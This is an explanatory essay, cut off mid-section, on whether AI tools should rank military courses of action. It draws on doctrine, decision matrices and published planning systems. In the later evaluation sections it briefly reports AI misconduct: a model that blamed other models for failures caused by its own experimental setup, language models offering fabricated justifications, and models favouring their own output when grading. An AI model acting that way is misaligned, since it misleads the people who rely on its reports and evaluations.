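# Should AI planning tools rank courses of action when military staffs must recommend one?

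## What a military staff owes its commander

Before a military force acts, its commander and staff plan how it will carry out its mission. The staff are the officers who gather information, develop possible plans and advise the commander, who alone decides and answers for the result. Each possible plan is called a course of action (COA), a complete way of carrying out the mission in enough detail that the staff can compare it with others. Under military doctrine, the published guidance on how armed forces plan and fight, a staff generally develops several COAs, compares them and gives the commander a staff recommendation, which states the COA it advises choosing and why.

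*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports that several countries are developing artificial intelligence (AI) tools that generate courses of action, and it describes automated planning as essential to future warfare. Such a tool can also score the courses of action and recommend one. Some writers want planning tools to do this. Others want the tools to present several options and leave the ranking to people, arguing that a machine's recommendation may bias the choice. Much of this disagreement is about psychology, but it starts from the question of what the staff owes the commander and whether a tool can supply any part of it.

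### From the mission to the decision

Suppose that a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, must cross a river, and that the enemy holds the far bank. The brigade's staff begins with mission analysis. It works out what the order from higher headquarters requires, how much time and equipment the brigade has, and what the enemy is likely to do. It then develops three COAs:

- COA A is a direct crossing at a ford, a shallow place where vehicles can drive through.
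- COA B is a crossing downstream, on the enemy's flank.
- COA C is a helicopter landing on the far bank, with a feint (an attack meant only to mislead) at the ford.

The staff plays each COA out against the enemy's likely moves, compares the results and takes them to the commander, who decides. Orders follow.

Armed forces divide these steps a little differently. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older staff manual, lists seven: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. The Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a later reference guide for staffs, keeps comparison as the fifth step and approval as the sixth. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has a similar sequence. It also bears on British practice, because the United Kingdom adopts NATO doctrine wherever it can instead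 of writing its own, according to the version of NATO's *AJP-01* with British additions. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) has six steps and combines comparison and decision into one.

A good deal of selection takes place before anyone compares anything. NATO has the staff put every tentative COA through five tests:

- feasibility: do time, space and resources allow it?
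- acceptability: are the likely gains worth the expected cost in casualties, materiel and side effects?
- completeness and compliance: does it answer who, what, when, where, why and roughly how, and does it follow doctrine?
- exclusivity: does it differ enough from the other COAs to have advantages and disadvantages of its own?
- suitability: does it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance?

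The staff must repair a COA that fails any of these criteria or drop it without showing it to the commander. If the brigade has no helicopters, COA C fails on feasibility. A fourth COA that crossed at the ford two hours later than COA A would fail on exclusivity, because it differs from COA A only in its start time.

The commander also narrows the list. NATO planners brief the surviving drafts early so that the commander can rule some out, add others or change parts of them. The U.S. Marine Corps holds the same kind of meeting, called a rough-cut brief, to avoid spending time on plans the commander would never approve. So even when a slide shows three COAs with no preference marked, officers have already removed the options they judged inferior or impossible.

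COA analysis usually means a war game. In the Marine Corps version, each turn has a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction, with a group of officers called the red cell playing the enemy. For COA A, the lead battalion might drive into the ford, the red cell might shell it, and the brigade's players might respond by laying smoke and firing on the guns. An arbiter decides what would happen if the players cannot agree, and a recorder enters the findings on a worksheet. Under NATO's approach, the staff would ideally play each COA against both the enemy's most likely plan and its most dangerous one, which means six games for the river crossing. In NATO's view, a war game yields only data points about risk and opportunity, and does not validate or invalidate a COA.

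### How a staff compares courses of action

Before the war game starts, the commander chooses the standards against which the staff will judge each course of action (COA). NATO calls these selection criteria, and the Marine Corps calls them evaluation criteria. Marine Corps examples include risk, a limit on casualties, the earliest time the operation can begin, and the effect on the local population. Choosing the criteria this early is a partial safeguard, since an officer who already favors one COA has less chance to pick the standards under which it looks best. It is only partial because Marine planners may recommend criteria to the commander in the same briefing at which they present the COAs.

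NATO asks the planning group to compare courses of action in four ways. The group sets out the advantages and disadvantages of each, applying the same criteria with the same weights throughout. It judges how well each one satisfies the commander's criteria. It rates how each performed against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous plans, including the expected effectiveness, cost and risk of every pairing. Finally, it updates its assessment of risk. The commander may choose the method for judging courses of action against the commander's criteria, and NATO's suggestions range from free text and one-word grades such as good, medium and bad to numerical ratings and rank order.

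The Army's guide includes an example of a decision matrix, a table with criteria down one side and COAs across the top. In a weighted matrix the staff multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the column. With four criteria, the total for a COA is

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

where s is the score on a criterion and w is the weight of that criterion. Here is a matrix for the river crossing with invented scores, in which 3 marks the best of the three COAs on a criterion and 1 the worst.

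| | COA A (ford) | COA B (downstream) | COA C (helicopters and feint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Low losses | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Surprise | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ease of supply | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total, all weights equal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total, speed counted double | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Total, losses counted double | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Total, surprise counted double | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The three courses of action tie when the criteria are weighted equally. With the same scores, doubling the weight on speed puts A first, doubling the weight on losses puts B first, and doubling the weight on surprise puts C first. Real matrices are seldom so evenly balanced, but any close comparison is sensitive to the weights to some degree, so whoever sets them may determine the recommendation.

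The scores in the matrix are also only ranks. The gap between 3 and 2 on speed might be ten minutes and the gap between 2 and 1 six hours, yet the sum treats them as equal. The U.S. Marine Corps distrusts such totals because military operations are nonlinear. A very small input can have an outsized effect, so numerical weighting gives only limited insight into the merits of one COA over another.

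At the end of NATO's comparison, the planning group is to prioritize the COAs and recommend the one with the highest probability of mission success that stays within the commander's attitude to risk and within acceptable human, material and financial costs. A weighted matrix lets a COA's strength in one area offset a weakness in another, but under NATO's rule no strength can make up for exceeding a limit. Two honest staffs could therefore recommend different COAs from the same war games. If COA A would probably lose more lives than the commander will accept, NATO's rule excludes it however fast it is, whereas a matrix that counts speed double ranks it first.

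If a staff gives a probability of success, that figure is a judgment. Six war games, each played once by people who know one another, do not yield a probability in any statistical sense. A planning tool that simulates a crossing ten thousand times could produce a figure that looks much more like a measurement, but it would still depend on what the tool's designers assumed about the enemy.

### The recommendation and the commander's reply

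Four things must be ready before a NATO commander decides: a prioritized list of courses of action (COAs), the one the staff recommends, the rationale for selecting it, and the commander's personal analysis behind the selection criteria. NATO staffs therefore owe their commander a ranking as well as a recommendation. The planning group normally presents both in a decision briefing, along with a situation update, the assumptions behind each COA and the war game findings.

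The commander then asks the subordinate commanders for their views and chooses on the basis of the staff's advice and personal estimate, experience and judgment. NATO lists four possible replies to the staff. If the staff recommends COA B, the brigade commander may accept a COA in full, whether B or C, or accept one with modifications, such as B with an earlier start. The commander may also merge COAs, for instance by landing the helicopters of C downstream to protect the crossing in B, or tell the staff to develop a new one.

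American joint doctrine, which governs operations that combine the services, has long contained a similar list. The 2011 edition of the joint planning manual, JP 5-0, gave the commander five possible replies: agree with the recommendation, agree with modifications, select a different course of action, direct the use of one the staff never formally considered, or defer the decision and consult further. Before replying, the commander was to apply the results of their own analysis and comparison. This requirement matters to any argument about bias because a commander who arrives at the briefing with a view already formed, as the manual expected, can notice where the staff's view differs instead of having only the staff's account to go on.

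This guidance is less binding than the word "doctrine" may suggest. A notice on the website of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, in force since January 2019, describes joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations. NATO likewise distinguishes its planning policy, which is prescriptive, from its doctrine, which it calls descriptive. A staff that brought its commander three COAs and no recommendation would depart from professional guidance, but it would hardly be at fault if the commander had asked for the options in that form. Commanders can also cut the comparison short, as when urgency leads a NATO commander to order work on a single COA.

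### Where the duty is weaker

The Marine Corps gives the staff a smaller role. Its planners analyze each COA separately on an evaluation worksheet, using the commander's criteria and their own judgment. They then draft a second worksheet comparing the COAs and circulate both as early as they can. But the commander leads the discussion of relative merits, compares the COAs, and selects the one that seems best able to accomplish the mission. The Marine Corps says only that the commander "may solicit" recommendations from the staff and subordinates, in which case someone records them on the comparison worksheet. Marine Corps University's *COA Comparison and Decision*, a training course, assigns the comparison mainly to the commander or a designated representative (the deputy commander, chief of staff or operations officer). The planning team supplies supporting information, and subordinate commanders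 and staffs provide input.

A Marine staff can thus meet its obligations by filling in a worksheet thoroughly, without stating a preference. The commander may then select a COA, modify one, order a new one, perhaps combining the best parts of several, or discard them all and return to an earlier step. None of these options involves agreeing with the staff, because the staff may not have recommended anything. This arrangement may change. When the Corps reissued the 2020 text with minor changes in January 2026, it announced that it would begin planning a complete rewrite or a major revision.

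The level of command also matters. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, which is no longer current, required combatant commands, the large American headquarters that each cover a region or a function, to give the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense multiple feasible options. The 2011 edition already allowed a joint commander to send two or more valid COAs to higher authority. Options are useful at that level because a defense secretary weighs alliances, budgets and public consent, and a military headquarters has no mandate to settle those trade-offs. A headquarters can still make a recommendation by forwarding three COAs and marking the one it prefers.

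Military staffs do not all have to recommend a course of action (COA), and this weakens two arguments about planning tools. A recommendation is optional in the Marine Corps, so the argument that tools should recommend because staffs must does not hold for every service. Senior leaders do ask for options, which is a reason for tools to present an unranked set, but a brigade or joint staff may have to name one COA by the end of the morning.

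### Completed staff work

The strongest demand on the staff comes from an older American rule, completed staff work, which Lerch (1942) defined in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* as studying a problem and presenting a solution in such form that the commander has only to approve or disapprove it. Colonel Archer Lerch drafted the memorandum for the Provost Marshal General, the head of the U.S. Army's military police, and the *Army and Navy Journal* published it on January 29, 1942. Another copy, headed *Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, contains the passage that later staffs took most seriously. The staff officer is to study, write, restudy and rewrite until there is "a single proposed action", the best of all those considered. The officer's job is to advise the chief what to do rather than ask, which is a failing of the inexperienced.

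The origin of the text is not quite settled. A blog post titled *Completed Staff Work* records a rival attribution to Brigadier G.E.R. Smith, a Canadian supply officer who released it in 1943. The dates suggest that Smith may have reissued an American memorandum from a year earlier, in which case the two accounts are compatible. On either account, the text was an internal rule for one headquarters section, described in its opening as the doctrine of that office. Nothing in it concerns war games or the comparison of battle plans. Much of it deals with paperwork, such as the rule that a good staff officer drafts a letter the chief can sign instead of writing the chief a memorandum.

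Applied to the river crossing, the rule would have the staff compare A, B and C in private and bring the commander a finished order for B. The commander would have two replies instead of NATO's four. This is fast and gives the work to the staff, who have more time, but it hides the alternatives from the commander. A commander who dislikes B can send it back but cannot easily choose C without having seen it, and a tired commander will probably sign. If a machine's single recommendation is dangerous because the commander has nothing to compare it with, then completed staff work exposed commanders to the same danger long before planning tools existed.

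### What the recommendation is for

A recommendation is useful partly because it condenses the staff's analysis. The war games and comparisons for three courses of action can fill dozens of pages, and a brigade commander may have only twenty minutes. NATO wants a presentation that is brief but detailed enough to identify the focal points, and a recommendation with its main reasons is the most compact summary a staff can give.

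A recommendation also commits the staff. NATO refers to a coordinated staff recommendation, which implies that the sections have dealt with their differences before the briefing. The logistics officer may think the downstream crossing in COA B will run short of fuel on the second day, while the operations officer thinks the crossing will be finished by then. A list of advantages and disadvantages can include both opinions without anyone deciding between them. To recommend B, the staff has to argue the question out, and the commander can then hold the named officers who backed B to their advice.

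A staff also owes its commander reasons for its recommendation, because the commander cannot question a bare preference. If the staff recommends course B because the enemy's reserve needs three hours to reach the downstream site, the commander can ask where the three hours came from. Under NATO doctrine, the commander should in turn explain the decision, including the risks accepted.

These purposes can conflict. The more a staff condenses, the less there is to challenge, and the completed staff work memorandum clearly favors brevity, telling officers not to worry the chief with long explanations. Software could also serve some of these purposes better than others. It can condense an analysis, perhaps better than a tired officer, and it can print reasons for someone to question. Commitment is harder to delegate to a planning tool, which has no career to lose. If COA B fails, the commander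 can ask the operations officer to account for the advice, and that prospect presumably makes the officer more careful in giving it.

### What a planning tool can put before the staff

Much of the debate depends on distinguishing the forms a tool's output can take. For the river crossing, a tool that gives one recommendation would return "COA B", with or without reasons. A ranked list would put the options in order of preference or give each one a score, such as 11 points for B, 10 for C and 9 for A. B is still the recommendation because it ranks first, but the scores also show that C came close, which "COA B" alone would not show.

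An unranked option set presents A, B and C with no stated preference, order of merit or overall score, but it can still imply a ranking. The first four rows of the matrix above, without the totals, are unranked by definition, yet any officer can add up the three short columns in a few seconds. Even a plain list has to put one of the three options first, which may suggest a preference.

In the remaining form, the tool critiques a plan the officers have already chosen. After settling on course of action B, they use the tool to look for problems, such as an approach road that floods in spring or an enemy reserve that could arrive before the first vehicles are across. The tool doesn't propose a course of action of its own, so the staff must do some work first, which may be either the main advantage of this form or its main drawback.

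In their sections on comparison and decision, the NATO and U.S. Marine Corps manuals assign every task to people, and nothing there requires a planning tool to recommend a course of action. NATO's planning group compares, prioritizes and recommends. Marine planners fill in the worksheets, and the commander decides. The Marine Corps manual does give software a supporting role. Computer modeling is one way to run a war game, and a casualty estimator, which may be a program or a sheet of paper, helps the arbiter judge the outcome of a battle, but no one expects it to recommend a course of action.

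Under these manuals, the duty to recommend belongs to the staff, whether or not a planning tool ranks the courses of action. If a tool returns "B, C, A" and the staff passes the list on unread, the staff still owes the commander a recommendation. The list becomes a staff recommendation once the officers have adopted it and can defend it. The manuals do not forbid a tool to rank, and a NATO commander's freedom to choose the method of comparison seems to allow it. Doctrine therefore settles who must answer for the recommendation but not what the tool should display, which has to be decided by the display's effects.

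The argument is mainly about two possible effects, anchoring and automation bias. In anchoring, the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. Suppose the intelligence officer would have put COA B's chance of success at 50 percent, but first sees a tool's estimate of 80 percent. She works through the evidence herself, but the tool's estimate still raises hers to 65 percent. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. An officer with this bias sees the tool's answer, COA B, finds it plausible and never opens the report on the flooded road.

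Anchoring depends on sequence and does not require a machine. A chief of staff who opens the meeting by praising course of action B can anchor everyone in the room. A tool avoids anchoring the officers if it withholds its answer until they have written down their own. That delay may not cure automation bias, which depends on trust and effort. Officers who have reached their own conclusion can still abandon it when the tool shows a different one, without checking which is right.

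## The case for a planning tool that recommends

Many staffs must rank their courses of action and recommend the best, so a tool that does staff work should do the same. If a captain brought the brigade commander three sketches of a river crossing and would not say which was best, the commander would probably send the captain back to finish the job. Anchoring and automation bias are reasons to treat a tool's recommendation with care, but they do not show that officers would decide better without it.

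This argument is consistent with having the tool do the analysis and the officers do the ranking. The rest of the case is about what the officers would lose under that arrangement.

Military staffs would lose information if a planning tool did not rank courses of action. Suppose a tool simulates a river crossing many times, and course of action A fails in nine runs out of ten while B fails in two. A screen that presents A and B only as two options, each with some advantages and disadvantages, leaves out the simulation's most useful result. The officers must then reconstruct the comparison by hand or do without it.

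Without a ranking, officers would also lose a chance to object. A tool that generates thousands of plans and displays three has applied some rule to pick the three, even if it displays them as equals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems structure the decision before a human enters it. This applies to an unranked set of options as much as to a recommendation. If the tool ranks B above C and gives a reason, an officer can question that reason as a commander would question the staff's. The officer can't dispute a preference that shaped the list if the tool doesn't show it.

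The staff may also lack the time to work out more than one COA for the crossing in full, with routes, timings, artillery support and fuel. Somebody then has to pick that COA while all three are still rough drafts. A quick ranking of the drafts, even a poor one, gives the staff a reason for choosing it other than that it was suggested first.

### The Swedish method

The value of a ranking depends on what goes into it. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency explain theirs in unusual detail in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025). Their method supports a mechanized battalion, a force of tanks and infantry in armored vehicles, during an operation. In their test scenario, an enemy battalion advances west across Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. The map has 14 boxes, which are areas where a fight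 could take place, and a course of action is mainly an assignment of the defending platoons to boxes. With 16 different platoons, there are 14¹⁶ possible assignments, or about two billion billion, so the program has to search for good ones.

The program starts with 256 assignments that a statistical method spreads evenly over the possibilities. Sometimes it makes a new one by taking an existing assignment, favoring those with better scores, and moving one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one. More often it uses a genetic algorithm, which combines two good assignments by taking each platoon's box from one or the other and occasionally makes a random change. Whenever a new assignment joins the pool, the program discards the worst. With ten platoons, it needs to test only about 4,500 assignments, which takes roughly seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

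The program tests an assignment by simulating the battle. Platoons drive to their boxes, and a fight begins wherever the two sides meet. The program takes losses from tables produced by the U.S. Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. These losses depend on the ratio of forces and on whether a side is attacking, defending or meeting the enemy on the move. A unit that falls to 30 percent of its original combat value drops out. If the defenders win a fight, the program tries many ways of redeploying the survivors and continues with the best.

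It then gives the whole battle a single score:

X = R + 0.2 × (own losses) − 0.1 × (enemy losses)

R is the enemy strength left at the end, which could break through the defense. The program measures strength on a scale where 1.0 is a fully capable armored battalion. A lower R is better, and an R below zero means the defenders have stopped the enemy.

An invented example shows how the weights affect the ranking. The enemy force starts at 1.0, and lower scores rank higher. One plan destroys the whole enemy force with own losses of 0.3, so it scores 0 + 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. A more cautious plan has own losses of only 0.05 but lets 0.1 of the enemy through, so it scores 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.02. The first plan therefore ranks higher. If the weight on own losses were 1 instead of 0.2, the scores would be 0.20 and 0.06, and the cautious plan would rank first. Schubert and colleagues chose their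 weights to put stopping the enemy ahead of saving their own platoons. That is reasonable for a defense of this kind, but under doctrine a commander makes this sort of choice.

Schubert and colleagues argue against showing only the best plan, because the user could only accept or reject it, with no room to apply their own expertise, and might end up ignoring the system. Showing the ten best plans would not help much either, since most would be near copies. The program therefore groups plans with similar positions and similar scores into clusters, and displays the ten best clusters as circles. The number in each circle is the cluster's rank, and cluster 1 contains the best plan found. The color of a smaller circle inside shows the score of the cluster's best plan, from blue for a win through white to red for a defeat. Text beside the circle lists where the platoons typically go. The officer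 can also follow a chosen plan through its battles. The best plan for seven platoons, for example, sends a small force to delay the enemy in box 8 and fights the decisive battle in box 12.

The seven-platoon case is also good evidence that a ranking contains information. The program sorted its plans into 51 clusters, and only two of them included any plan that stopped the enemy. Without the numbers and colors, an officer would see ten options and could not tell which eight lose even at their best. If a designer who opposed ranking dropped the losing clusters, much as a staff drops a COA that fails a feasibility test, the tool would still be using the score to choose the options, but without showing it.

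But the method has large gaps. The simulation ignores terrain and weather. The enemy follows routes recorded from a 2003 demonstration, whatever happens in the battle, so the ranking applies to only one enemy plan, where NATO would prefer two. Schubert and colleagues also leave open how officers and the system should interact. Their results concern the search and the simulated battles, and do not show whether officers who see the circles make better choices.

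### A single recommendation with reasons

The architecture that Park and colleagues proposed in April 2026 goes further. It starts with the order from higher headquarters and ends with one recommended course of action (COA). A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, extracts the unit's tasks from the order. Other models combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy, and use the enemy's doctrine and the terrain to estimate where unseen units are likely to be. AI then generates friendly COAs and plays each one against the most likely enemy COA in a simulated war game.

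The war game scores each course of action (COA) on its probability of success, expected rate of damage and reliability, and the system recommends the one it rates as optimal. It also shows commanders and staff how it derived each predicted outcome, in which phases of the operation the advantages and disadvantages appear, and what may need adjusting. Park and colleagues consider these explanations essential because a commander needs them to judge whether the COA really is optimal. They would leave the final decision with the commander.

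This is close to the staff recommendation NATO wants, which states a preference and its rationale. Park and colleagues are less clear about how the system chooses. In one place it weighs the strengths and weaknesses of each COA together, and in another it selects the COA with the highest likelihood of success. The difference could be serious. If COA A had a 71 percent chance of success with heavy losses and COA B a 70 percent chance with light ones, the system would recommend A under the second rule, but almost any commander would want B.

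The war game's standard for a good plan would also come partly from people, because Park and colleagues suggest training it on COAs that experts judged best in tactical discussions, along with doctrine and records of past combat. A high score might then mean that a plan resembles what experts have preferred before, which is useful to know but is not a forecast of the battle. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, so nobody knows how often its recommendations would be right.

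### COA-GPT and the score that came too late

An earlier American system, the Army Research Laboratory's *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), left the choice to the user. It gave GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated language model, extracts from doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit. Within seconds it could return several courses of action, each with a name, a statement of purpose and a map with arrows. The user picked a favorite and asked for changes in plain language. The system simulated the plan and reported how well it did only after the user had approved a final version.

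The simulation used a modified version of the computer game *StarCraft II*. The mission was to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. The evaluation also counted casualties on both sides. Without human feedback, COA-GPT's text-only version scored more total points on average than earlier AI methods, and the best version with feedback came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's total. Its plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, while the other players could adjust throughout the battle.

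In this design the user chooses from an unranked set of options, but the model is instructed to explain why each COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, so each option comes with an argument for it and none against it. The experiments did not test the choice between options, because the model was prompted for a single COA and the human feedback followed a fixed script.

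Someone who favors ranking would object that COA-GPT shows users simulation results only after they have chosen a COA. The system can run the simulations needed to compare the options, and running them before the choice would take some computing time but give users casualty figures for each COA. The points total alone would be a poor guide, though, because a plan that loses five units and destroys five gets the same points from those exchanges as a plan that avoids them.

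### What tools in service provide

Later American projects have planned for software to compare courses of action. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a planning system that the company Scale AI would build for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The unit said the system was for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (Defense One, 2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would draft plans and orders, play out courses of action in automated war games, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. According to the contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) would also "refine proposed courses of action".

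A comparison of advantages, disadvantages and risks does not have to rank the options, and a NATO staff lists all three before it prioritizes its COAs. These statements therefore describe a tool that analyzes several COAs, but they do not show whether it ranks them. An official told Defense One that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge for simulation and COA assessment in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in an interview reproduced in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. "Assessment" is similarly broad, and could mean anything from a paragraph on each COA to a table of scores.

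Targeting tools show priorities more openly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists what decision-support systems can give different users. An officer who directs artillery for a corps would see likely threats, the priority for engaging them and the units best able to do so, in effect a ranking and a recommendation. A logistics planner would see which units may run short of ammunition and options for resupplying them. A combatant commander would receive suggestions for reducing a risk or deterring an adversary. The paper's main example is Maven Smart System, which every American combatant command had licenses to use by early 2026. Park and colleagues cite a press report that the language model Claude helps Maven's users prioritize potential targets.

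Newer products are still described as offering options. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on a tool built from software agents and on continuing concern about the agents' power and governance. But a target list is easier to rank than a set of battle plans, because an artillery officer will often engage the second target after the first, whereas a brigade that crosses at a ford cannot also cross downstream with the same battalions. The spread of ranked targets therefore shows that armed forces will accept a machine's priorities, but not that the same approach suits courses of action.

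### What the score leaves out

The main objection is that a score covers only what the designers modeled. The Swedish program does not model weather, so it cannot lower a plan's score for a flooded road. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a 2025 article in a Marine Corps University journal, argues that mathematical models leave out much of war's uncertainty and its moral and human side. It cites the "body count" of Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary who used enemy deaths to measure progress in Vietnam. On a smaller scale, COA-GPT also scores what is easy to count when it awards 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed.

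A 2025 report on AI for military decision-making by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives further reasons for doubt. Software can predict a shell's path from physical laws, but no model can predict an enemy commander's actions as accurately, and better software will not remove all of that uncertainty. Data about combat are scarce, and deception or the placement of sensors may skew them. CSET also warns that language models can produce false information in confident language, give made-up justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

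The point about fabricated justifications most weakens the case for recommending, which relies on officers being able to challenge a preference by examining its reasons. The Swedish method ranks plans by a formula, so anyone can check that one plan outranks another because it lets less of the enemy through. A language model may give a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer, and an officer who refutes that reason has not tested the recommendation. IAPS adds that users can rarely verify a recommendation independently under time pressure, so even a genuine reason may go unexamined.

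Supporters of ranking can reply that a tool need not print a bare total. It can show the score on each criterion, so that the officers see that B leads on losses and trails on speed, and it can show how uncertain each figure is. This answers a good part of the objection, provided that the uncertainty is the right kind. If a tool simulates COA B ten thousand times and it succeeds in 70 percent of the runs, the usual margin of error is

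1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009

or about one percentage point. That margin covers only the luck of the simulated runs. If the enemy's reserve arrives after one hour instead of three, B's chance might drop to 40 percent, and the margin would give no hint of it. An honest display would show the result under both assumptions and point out whether the ranking changes.

The published systems do not yet show officers how uncertain the outcome of a particular plan is. Goecks and Waytowich note that their game is mostly deterministic, so the spread in their results comes from differences among the plans COA-GPT produced. In the Swedish work, the error bars on a cluster run from its best plan to its worst.

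A language model that both writes and judges COAs may also favor its own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce a model's bias toward its own output. If a model drafts three COAs, the operations officer adds a fourth, and the same model ranks all four, it may rank the officer's plan too low.

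Current models can also do poor analysis and misread the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that attempted tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round of the tests, in which the two best models met on average 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for a person's work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set up an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. A planning tool could likewise enter too little fuel for the helicopters and report that COA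 C does not work. None of Epoch's tasks was military, but the models did worse on tasks that involved judgment, and planning a battle calls for at least as much judgment as planning a research project.

One result is more favorable to ranking. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports on a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the work. The center also tried AI judges, which overrated two newer models by factors of about 2.5 and 3 but put the models in roughly the right order, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. A machine's ranking may therefore deserve more trust than its scores. However, the order came from averages over about two hundred projects, which smooth out individual mistakes, and a staff has only three or four courses of action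 to compare.

This evidence counts mostly against letting a language model grade its own plans. It counts less against a tool in which the model drafts the COAs and a separate simulation scores them by a published formula, because the formula does not depend on who wrote the plan. Officers could enter their own COA on equal terms. The commander could approve the formula's weights before the tool runs, as commanders already choose the criteria before the staff's war game.

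## The case for a tool that offers options without ranking them

Even if the commander approves the weights in advance, a tool that ranks courses of action gives officers an answer before they have worked out their own. Some writers on military AI think the tool should instead show officers more of what is possible and leave the choice to them. French and Lindsay (2022) argue for this at length in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* and call such a tool an option generator.

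### The option generator

French and Lindsay first argue that people who work among automated systems trust them too much, becoming observers who stop checking what the systems report. They cite flight-simulator experiments on automation bias. Their main military example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis radar system classified the airliner as a fighter, and none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed, although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian signals.

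The next premise is that moral judgment decays without use. Many armed forces teach ethics as a set of virtues, such as courage and honesty, which people acquire by practicing them. An officer who only watches a machine weigh objectives against lives gets no practice, and may later fail to notice when the machine's plan is illegal or unethical. French and Lindsay compare moral judgment to navigating by the stars, which the U.S. Naval Academy stopped requiring and later reinstated, partly because sailors who can navigate without GPS are better able to tell when GPS is wrong.

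They also argue that responsibility blurs when an AI system offers only one option. Suppose it offers troops a single target, the troops accept it, and innocent people die. Investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the on-site technician, and perhaps nobody would answer for the deaths. People remain culpable if they make every decision themselves. They further argue that early adopters of new weapons do not reliably win wars, but this bears more on how fast to adopt AI than on what a planning screen should display.

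French and Lindsay conclude from these premises that the system must never present only one course of action, because a lone option becomes "the voice of authority". Where time permits, it should set out the pros and cons of each option. They expect this to help officers under stress, who may fixate on one part of a problem or see only two choices when there are more. For example, the system might remind a brigade staff of the downstream crossing when they think they must either force the ford or wait for reinforcements. It could also recite the rules of engagement, but people would interpret them.

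French and Lindsay do not discuss the order of the options or whether the tool may mark a preference. A list that put B first, C second and A third, with the pros and cons of each, would satisfy their rule as written.

### From several options to unranked ones

Some of their premises support going further and removing the ranking better than others do. An officer who would accept "COA B" from a machine might just as easily accept the top line of a ranked list, and experiments are needed to measure how much the extra lines help.

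A war game at the U.S. Army War College on July 18, 2025, fits the worry about authority. One team asked Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI, for solutions as soon as the organizers allowed it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the first recommendation ignored limits on resources and that the players realized this only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and no other team received several options for comparison. Three plans that all ignored the same limits might have misled the players just as badly.

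The premise about moral practice gives the best support for leaving the options unranked, because weighing them is the skill to be practiced. A ranked list lets an officer skip the weighing. But a list of pros and cons also leaves the officer less to weigh, because someone or something has already decided which effects count as advantages.

Responsibility is clearer when the commander picks from an unranked set, but only if the set contains a real choice. A tool could return one workable course of action and two that no brigade could carry out. That output would satisfy the rule against single options, but the commander would still have only one plan to approve.

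### Campaign planning at U.S. Forces Japan

Another argument for withholding a ranking is that a machine has no authority to decide which objective matters most, even if its ranking would bias nobody. Denzel (2026) makes this argument in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, drawing on experience as a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, the headquarters for American forces in that country.

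The planners there used language models to summarize, draft and reframe throughout their work on a campaign plan. They worked mostly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven Smart System, and they also tried Ask Sage, a service with models from several companies. Among other things, the models produced framings of the headquarters itself, each of which defined the command's roles, missions and functions and arranged its tasks under them.

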